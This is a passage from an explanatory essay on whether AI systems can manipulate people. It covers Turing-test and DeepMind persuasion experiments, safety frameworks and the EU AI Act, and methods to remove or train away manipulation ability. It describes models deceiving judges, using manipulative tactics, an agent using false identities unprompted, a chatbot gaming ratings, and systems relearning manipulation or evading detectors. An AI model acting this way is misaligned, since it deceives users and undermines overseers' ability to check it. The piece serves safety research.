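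Jones and Bergen ran the test with 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid participants. Each game lasted up to five minutes, and they analysed 1,023 games. They told every language model to convince the judge that it was human. In some games, they also gave it a character to play: an introverted 19-year-old who likes internet culture, usually writes fewer than five words at a time and never ends a sentence with a full stop. The table shows how often judges took the machine for the human:

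| System | With the character | Without the character |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| LLaMA-3.1-405B | 56% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | not tested | 21% |
| ELIZA | not tested | 23% |

Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that judges weren't just guessing. They conclude that GPT-4.5 and LLaMA passed when given the character to play.

Playing a character doubled GPT-4.5's success rate, though it is very unlikely to have improved the model's reasoning. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Not knowing something was one of the best clues that a witness was human. A machine therefore does better if it hides some of what it knows, and the instructions for the character included not pretending to have wide knowledge.

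Jones and Bergen reply that simple tricks can't fully explain the result, because in every game the machine had to seem more human than a real person. They are right that it had to hold a convincing conversation. But a machine that judges couldn't tell apart from people would win half the time. GPT-4.5's score of 73% suggests that it matched the judges' idea of a person better than the real people did, which isn't the same as thinking as well as they do.

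Critics have long objected that the usual version of the Turing test requires the machine to deceive, while the person need only be honest. In 19% of games, the judge asked outright whether a witness was human, and a machine that always told the truth would have given itself away, however intelligent it was. Failing this version is therefore poor evidence that a machine lacks intelligence, because it may have failed only by being honest. In some passages, Turing instead has a man and a machine both pretend to be women, which would give both a reason to deceive.

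Passing the Turing test is mainly evidence of skill at a particular kind of deception. Jones and Bergen call the test an exacting measure of a model's ability to deceive people, and say that it tests humanlikeness directly but not intelligence. The result is therefore useful to someone worried about false identities online, but of very little use to someone choosing a system to write code.

### Does manipulation work?

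There is less reason to count manipulation as an ability if it seldom changes anyone's mind. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and, separately, how often people changed their beliefs or behaviour. They ran nine experiments for Google DeepMind with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, using the company's Gemini 3 Pro.

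Participants gave their opinion of a government policy, divided an imaginary sum between two investment funds or chose between two invented health supplements. A third of them then read cards that favoured one side. The others talked to the model, which had the hidden goal of winning them over to one side. With half of these people, it had instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. With the rest, it had no set tactics and had instructions not to deceive anyone or invent information.

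Akbulut and colleagues looked for eight tactics, including appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. In conversations about policy, at least one appeared in 30.3% of the model's replies when it was instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it was given only the goal. They didn't measure the rate for the other two topics.

They also ran simulated policy conversations in which another model played the participant. The manipulation rate was 64.5% when the model was instructed to manipulate, 22.3% when it was given only the goal of persuading the participant, and 1.9% when it simply had to help the participant decide. The goal alone therefore made the model manipulate more often, even without instructions to do so.

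The next table, calculated from the published results, shows the share of people who started on the opposite side and switched to the one the model or the cards favoured.

| Subject | Model told to manipulate | Model given only the goal | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Investment | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Health | 55% | 41% | 46% |

In the policy conversations, instructions to manipulate more than tripled the use of manipulative tactics, but the difference between 49% and 46% was not statistically significant. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model manipulates doesn't consistently predict how often it succeeds.

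That conclusion is fair, but it doesn't mean manipulation is useless. With health supplements, the manipulative version won over significantly more people than the other version. Across the three subjects, it did significantly better on three of the six measures of belief, and the other version did significantly better on none. The two didn't differ significantly on any of the six measures of behaviour, such as whether people staked a bonus on their investment plan.

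People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it attacked another group or raised doubts about sources of information. These are only correlations. The model may have appealed to fear or guilt because someone was already resisting, which would make those tactics look less effective than they are.

Deciding what counts as a tactic is also difficult. Akbulut and colleagues had a language model classify the replies. It correctly classified 95% of a set of clear examples that experts had labelled, but agreed with human raters on only 57% of a harder set. Random classification errors would make any real link between manipulation and success look weaker.

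The comparison with the cards shows how persuasive the model was, but not how much of that was due to manipulation. Most of its replies about policy contained none of the eight tactics, and much of the persuasion may have come from honest facts, as it seems to have in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues. The results also differed by country, especially between India and the other two, so a company can't safely assume that a model tested in one country will affect people the same way elsewhere.

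### Capability and conduct in safety rules

People who write safety rules have to decide whether to regulate capability or conduct. A capability rule applies once a model could manipulate people well enough to do serious harm, even if it never has, while a conduct rule applies when someone builds or uses a system that manipulates people, or when the system does so unprompted.

Google DeepMind mainly treats manipulation as a capability. In September 2025, it added harmful manipulation to the dangers for which it sets a "critical capability level", the point at which a model might enable severe harm without extra safeguards (Google DeepMind, 2025). Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, keeps the level for manipulation but calls it exploratory. A model reaches this level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in important situations, to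 an extent that could reasonably lead to severe harm. The company would then have to judge its safeguards adequate before releasing the model to the public.

This approach could catch a dangerous model before anyone had used it to manipulate people. But Google DeepMind classes manipulation as a *misuse* risk, one that comes from people using the model to harm others. In AISI's test, the agent used false identities on a software maintainer without being told to. The framework deals separately with models that act against their developers' wishes, but that part covers whether a model can understand its situation and get round oversight, not how well it manipulates outsiders. A model that was only moderately persuasive but manipulated people often might not reach either threshold.

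A capability rule also depends on who measures the capability. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the April version, describes that version as an improvement but criticizes it for still relying on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability.

In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, released in April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a capability that can trigger extra safeguards. It said it would address the risk through its rules for model behavior, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In June 2026, METR was still using version 2 to assess GPT-5.6 Sol.

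OpenAI's rules about use suit persuasion, which has many honest purposes, such as writing a convincing letter. But they don't require anyone to check before release whether a new model is much better at manipulating people than the last one. Enforcement also depends on investigators noticing the misuse, and people who have been manipulated may not know there is anything to report.

The European Union has rules of both kinds. Its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models requires developers who sign it to assess and reduce large-scale risks, including harmful manipulation. They must consider what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. The code covers influence on large populations or on people who make important decisions, so it is unlikely to help a single code reviewer whose project few people use.

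Article 5 of the EU's AI Act forbids selling or using an AI system that materially distorts people's behaviour through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, or by exploiting vulnerabilities such as age or disability, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The distortion can be the system's objective or its effect, so a company can't escape the ban just by showing that it didn't intend to distort anyone's behaviour. The ban applies to conduct, so it doesn't cover a model that could manipulate people but doesn't.

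Akbulut and colleagues point out that both the EU's law and its code define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. They argue that developers should also measure how often a model *tries* to manipulate people, because before release they can observe the model's behaviour much more reliably than its effects on the public. They also suggest that harms too small to count as significant for one person could add up across a society. Many of the people in their experiments changed their minds after talking to a model that used no manipulative tactics in most of its replies. Someone relying on Article 5 could therefore find it hard to show that the manipulation, rather than the honest part of the conversation, caused the harm.

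## Can the ability to manipulate be left out or removed?

Rules about manipulation would be easier to enforce if developers could build capable systems that were unable to manipulate anyone. They could try to avoid teaching a system about people, or to remove what it has learned about them. Alternatively, they could leave the ability in place and train the system not to use it.

### Keeping people out of the training

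*Thoughts on Human Models* (Kumar and Garrabrant, 2019) argues for AI that has no model of what people think, do or approve of. Its example is an AI system asked to design public transport for a new city. Engineers first test the system on data from made-up cities, and it produces sensible-looking plans, supported by measurements and arguments.

Kumar and Garrabrant think the engineers should trust these plans more if the system doesn't model people. Such a system is unlikely to make a bad plan look good except by luck. A system that can predict what inspectors will approve may learn to satisfy the inspectors instead of the passengers. The inspectors' judgement is then no longer independent of what the system knows, so we lose the safeguard that Kumar and Garrabrant describe as an independent audit.

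In an invented example, three systems each produce 100 plans, and inspectors approve 90% of the good ones. They also approve 10% of the bad plans from a system without a model of humans, but 60% of the bad plans from a system that knows what inspectors overlook.

| System | Good plans | Good plans approved | Bad plans approved | Share of approved plans that are good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human model | 20 | 18 | 8 | 69% |
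| Human model that helps only with inspectors | 20 | 18 | 48 | 27% |
| Human model that also improves the plans | 60 | 54 | 24 | 69% |

In the second row, approval is much weaker evidence that a plan is good. But knowledge of people should also help a system design transport for them, and in the third row this benefit exactly offsets the weaker inspection. The argument is therefore strongest for tasks where understanding people does little to improve the work, such as making a program run faster.

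Critics add that no audit can be completely independent, because a system whose plans suit people must have learned something about what people want. Kumar and Garrabrant accept that avoiding human models wouldn't solve the whole problem. If engineers keep adjusting a system until they like its plans, they may end up with one whose plans fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect the pressure towards such plans to be weaker than in a system that models people, because that system tailors its output more often than engineers make adjustments.

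### How close is modelling people to manipulating them?

Kumar and Garrabrant also claim that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space". An accurate model of people can predict their mistakes and how they will respond to different behaviour, so a small error in building the system could have serious results. In their toy example, a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of a system's objective. A system meant to solve puzzles would then solve none, while a system whose objective comes from human preferences would seek out what people most want to avoid.

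One critic asks whether a police force should then worry that a simple statistical program for predicting which crimes detectives will solve is too close to a program for committing the perfect crime. This is a good objection to the claim as Kumar and Garrabrant word it. The program only produces a probability, and it can't plan or act. However, a burglar could use the same program, unchanged, to choose crimes that the police were unlikely to solve. Similarly, an agent that already has a reason to manipulate people can use a model of them to do so, although modelling people isn't itself manipulation.

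The idea of closeness is more convincing when it concerns supervision. Suppose engineers can see roughly what a system is reasoning about. If the system designs transistors, any reasoning about people is a warning sign. But a system that has to get changes past a code reviewer will reason about the reviewer all the time, so the engineers must work out whether it is looking for a clear explanation or for a weakness in the reviewer. A ban on all reasoning about people would be crude, but easier to enforce than a ban on only the manipulative kind, and it would be worth having if systems could still do enough useful work under it.

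How much would remain is uncertain. Kumar and Garrabrant admit that somebody would have to turn a vague wish, such as better transport, into a precise task that doesn't depend on knowing about people, and precise instructions often leave out things we care about. The training data would also contain information about people, because even an abstract puzzle reveals something about its designer. Real software would reveal more, since programmers write comments and explanations in it for one another. For some jobs, imitating human thought may also be the best method, so a company that avoided it could lose to one that didn't.

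The world model theorem sets a firmer limit. If an agent is competent at enough long goals that depend on how reviewers react, its choices must encode information about those reactions. So the company could keep its system ignorant of reviewers only by having someone else deal with them.

### What supervision teaches

The most important objection to leaving people out is that human supervision itself teaches a system about humans. A system learns little about people when developers reward it for results, such as writing a program that passes an automatic test. Developers can also reward it for how it reached a result, by having people read its reasoning and rate each step. This may reveal dangerous reasoning before it does harm, but it also teaches the system what kind of reasoning people find convincing.

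A developer who keeps people out of the training therefore reduces the risk that a system learns how to satisfy its supervisors, but increases the risk that it learns to solve problems in ways nobody understands, because no one rates its reasoning. These risks are different enough that there is a good case for studying both approaches, even if one seems much more likely to work.

The critics who make this objection also think the task matters more than the source of the feedback. A system that designs transistors will learn mostly about transistors even if people rate its reasoning, while one that sells things will learn about people even if its only feedback is the number of sales. The two sides largely agree here, since both would prefer companies to use AI for science and engineering rather than marketing. This is also the easiest recommendation to follow, because it doesn't require removing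 all traces of humanity from the data.

### Science without people

A proposal called STEM AI applies this idea to science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Developers would train a system only on abstract problems in these subjects and inspect its internal workings to check that it wasn't reasoning about anything else. It could work on problems such as how proteins fold or how to build very small machines.

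AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is some evidence that a system can solve individual problems without learning about people. It learned from biological data, but it does only one kind of task. Most of the AI systems that now do mathematics or biology more generally are language models, which learned from human writing before any specialized training. Their success is therefore little evidence that a system could learn to do research without human writing. A mathematics system could get much of its later training from software that checks proofs, which would reduce what it learned about human approval, but it would still start with what it had learned from human writing.

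An AI system might be able to develop general reasoning from scratch, through a process more like evolution, instead of learning it from people. This would probably be much harder, and engineers might find the result harder to understand.

Excluding information about people from training also wouldn't necessarily prevent an AI system from learning to deceive. The poker program Pluribus learned to bluff without any examples of human play. To exclude every kind of reasoning useful for deception, a developer would have to exclude reasoning about agents in general, including other AI systems.

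Even a successful STEM AI might not stay ignorant of people. If it became much more capable and had goals of its own, it would have a reason to learn about the people who controlled its computers, and might do so quickly. Until then, its ignorance could help its supervisors, because a system that doesn't know anyone is watching has no reason to hide a dangerous plan. A STEM AI would do little directly to make other AI systems safe for people, since that requires reasoning about people, but its discoveries could make it easier for others to build those systems.

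### Removing what a system has learned

Developers could try to remove a model's understanding of minds after training it on human writing. In *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2025) altered theory of mind in small open language models by changing as little as 0.001% of their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. That would be about 80,000 parameters in a model with eight billion.

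The researchers first estimated how strongly each parameter affected the model's answers to theory-of-mind questions. They then did the same for ordinary text and left out the parameters that mattered most for it, to avoid damaging the model's general language ability. Finally, they replaced each chosen parameter with the average of the others in the same part of the network.

The questions resembled the story of Sally and her marble. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate", and the model must say what Sam believes is in it. Other versions removed the false belief, for example by making the label correct. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from five of the 15 models, before and after the change.

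| Model | False belief about contents | Correct label | Average of all eight question types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 66 → 32 | 84 → 83 | 62 → 49 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 88 → 96 | 74 → 64 | 61 → 52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69 → 67 | 81 → 65 | 61 → 51 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 55 → 25 | 75 → 63 | 67 → 43 |
| Jamba 1.5 Mini | 74 → 73 | 46 → 53 | 62 → 63 |

The first row comes closest to what a developer would want, because the model got much worse at recognising Sam's false belief but hardly any worse when the label was correct. In Llama 3.1 8B, the opposite happened. Llama 3 8B Instruct improved on the false belief question but got worse overall. Across the 14 models other than Jamba, the average score fell from about 57% to 46%, so the changes did damage the models, but often not the specific ability the questions are meant to test.

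Wu and colleagues explain this by how those 14 models keep track of where words are in a text. The models use a method called rotary position embedding, and the altered parameters are closely connected to it. When the researchers changed these parameters, the models got worse at copying out a passage, especially a long one, and most did worse on a broad test of knowledge. In one example, a part of the network that had attended to words such as "the" and "of" in the opening of *The Waste Land* began attending to commas. Jamba doesn't use this method, and the researchers found no small set of parameters that significantly reduced its theory of mind when changed.

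In an article from the Stevens Institute of Technology, co-author Denghui Zhang says the results suggest that models use patterns for tracking words to form internal "beliefs" and make social inferences. That may be right, but a model that can't keep track of a story will also misjudge what the characters know. The changes could therefore stop a model from using its knowledge of psychology without removing that knowledge. Wu and colleagues tried up to 25 sizes of change on each model and reported the most harmful, which probably makes the damage look somewhat larger than it would in a fresh test. However, random changes to the parameters did not cause such damage.

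### Is social reasoning in one place?

Newer research is mixed on whether developers could remove social reasoning without damaging other abilities. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on six models and 46 tasks covering language and formal, physical and social reasoning. For each task, the researchers identified the neurons (small units of the network) that seemed to matter most, then disabled them and measured how well the model did on every other task.

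Language separated most cleanly from other abilities. Disabling the neurons for one language task reduced performance on other language tasks by 20.4%, and on other kinds of tasks by less than 0.5%. Disabling the neurons for one social task reduced performance on other social tasks by only 7.9%, so most social ability survived. A developer who disabled the neurons for many social tasks at once might remove more social ability, but would also be more likely to damage other abilities.

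*How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?* (2026) gives reason for caution about such divisions. It examines Command A+, a large open model from Cohere with 128 sub-networks called experts, only a few of which process each piece of text. Some experts seemed to specialise in particular families of tasks. The researchers recorded this grouping before testing it by disabling experts, and most of the apparent specialisation disappeared. An expert is far larger than a neuron, so both results may be correct. But activity in part of a network during social tasks doesn't establish that the tasks depend on that part.

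A system might still be persuasive even if theory of mind were cleanly removed. Moore and colleagues found that o3 persuaded people while asking them very little about what they knew or wanted, and in political conversations much of the persuasion seems to have come from the number of facts presented. Removing the ability to persuade might therefore require removing fluent writing and general knowledge too. Deception might be easier to weaken, because sustaining a lie requires keeping track of what someone else believes. But explaining a change to a reviewer who has misunderstood it requires the same ability.

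### Would the skill come back?

Suppose engineers build a system with a separate part for manipulating people, and switch that part off. The system will still need a general ability to learn new skills, because nobody can build in every skill in advance. For example, it may have to repair a machine that doesn't exist yet. If manipulation would help it reach its goals, it could use that ability to relearn how to manipulate people.

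The researcher who made this argument draws a comparison with autism, but calls it controversial. On this account, some autistic people learn to understand others by general reasoning instead of social instinct, much as they would learn to fix a car engine. The comparison fits the finding that autistic children's skill at lying wasn't related to their understanding of false beliefs, but that study didn't test how the children had learned to lie. The argument about machines doesn't depend on the comparison, since it requires only that the system can learn and has something to gain.

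A system's gain from relearning manipulation depends on how long it works and what it remembers. In a hypothetical example, a system proposes one change per message, reviewers approve half of them, and manipulation would raise this to 60%. To relearn manipulation, the system must spend 200 messages on experiments that win no approvals, so it loses the 100 approvals it would otherwise have won. It then gains one extra approval for every ten messages and breaks even after another 1,000. A system that remembers its experiments and deals with reviewers for years would therefore have a good reason to relearn manipulation, if it cared about future approvals, while one that handles a single change and then forgets everything would have none.

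Similarly, when Williams and colleagues filtered out a chatbot's lies about bookings, the chatbot learned another way to get good ratings. The filtering had not removed any of its skills, and it still gained from good ratings.

Drexler's proposal to separate learning from use would help here, because a system that can't learn after its release can't relearn a skill. But language models can also learn from instructions and examples within a conversation. A malicious user could supply a guide to manipulating reviewers, and an agent with internet access could look one up.

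### Training a system not to use the ability

The remaining approach is to leave the ability in place and change what the system tends to do. This keeps the benefits of understanding people. A system that knows how manipulation works can recognise a fake account and warn the reviewer, and one that can tell what a reviewer has misunderstood can explain it honestly.

One proposal is to build a detector that responds whenever a system manipulates someone or reasons about how to. The detector would make the system abandon that line of reasoning, as if it were unpleasant. This should also discourage the system from acquiring the skill, since learning to manipulate involves reasoning about it. Its proposer expects that engineers could build a detector that mostly works, but doubts that they could build one that always does. The system would also need to have no motivation to disable the detector.

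A detector may become less informative once developers use it for training. Suppose 200 of a system's recorded reasoning steps involve manipulation, and the detector finds 190 of them before training and none afterwards. The system may have stopped reasoning about manipulation, except in the ten steps the detector missed, or it may still take all 200 steps in a form the detector doesn't recognise. To tell which, the developers would need another detector that they had never used in training.

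Disposition and capability also affect each other. People get better at chess partly because wanting to win makes them practise. An agent that wants approval may likewise practise whatever gets it approval, so a disposition can create a capability. Capability can also shape disposition, because training can reward a trick only if the system sometimes tries it, and a system that can't lie convincingly will seldom be rewarded for lying.

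Removing the skill and changing the motive may therefore work better together than either alone. A system that gains nothing from manipulation has no reason to relearn it, and if the skill is gone, a brief change in motives, such as one caused by an unusual prompt, is less likely to do harm before somebody notices. Rewarding the system for code that passes automatic tests, instead of for approval, would weaken the motive without requiring anyone to find manipulation inside the network. Bengio's Scientist AI relies more completely on removing the motive, since it would keep its knowledge of people but have no goals for what they do.

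### How long would each remedy last?

To compare these approaches, researchers could build four systems that are equally good at programming. One would learn from material that contains as little as possible about people. The other three would be copies of a model trained on ordinary human writing. The researchers would remove the social skills from one copy, train another to be honest, and leave the third unchanged.

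The researchers would first instruct each system to deceive a stand-in reviewer in a closed test, then train it on examples until it succeeded as often as the unchanged copy. The amount of training needed matters more than the first score. If the edited system needed 50 examples and the one that had never learned about people needed 50,000, the editing had probably hidden the skill without destroying it. The researchers should also measure how quickly each system learns an unrelated skill, in case one of them learns everything slowly.

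Next, they would let fresh copies of each system work with stand-in reviewers for several months and remember what they learned. Half the copies would be rewarded for approval, and half for code that passed automatic tests the system couldn't tamper with. If deleted skills come back because they are useful, the edited system should start manipulating reviewers again when rewarded for approval, but not when rewarded for working code. If it did so under both rewards, changing the reward wouldn't be enough to make the removal last.

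The researchers would also have to measure how much each remedy worsens the system's other abilities, for example by asking every system to explain a change to a confused reviewer. A company might accept a system that explains things badly if people could do the explaining. But if the copy trained to be honest stayed honest for months, even when approval was the only reward and nobody would have noticed a forgery, the company would have much less reason to give up a system that understands its reviewers.
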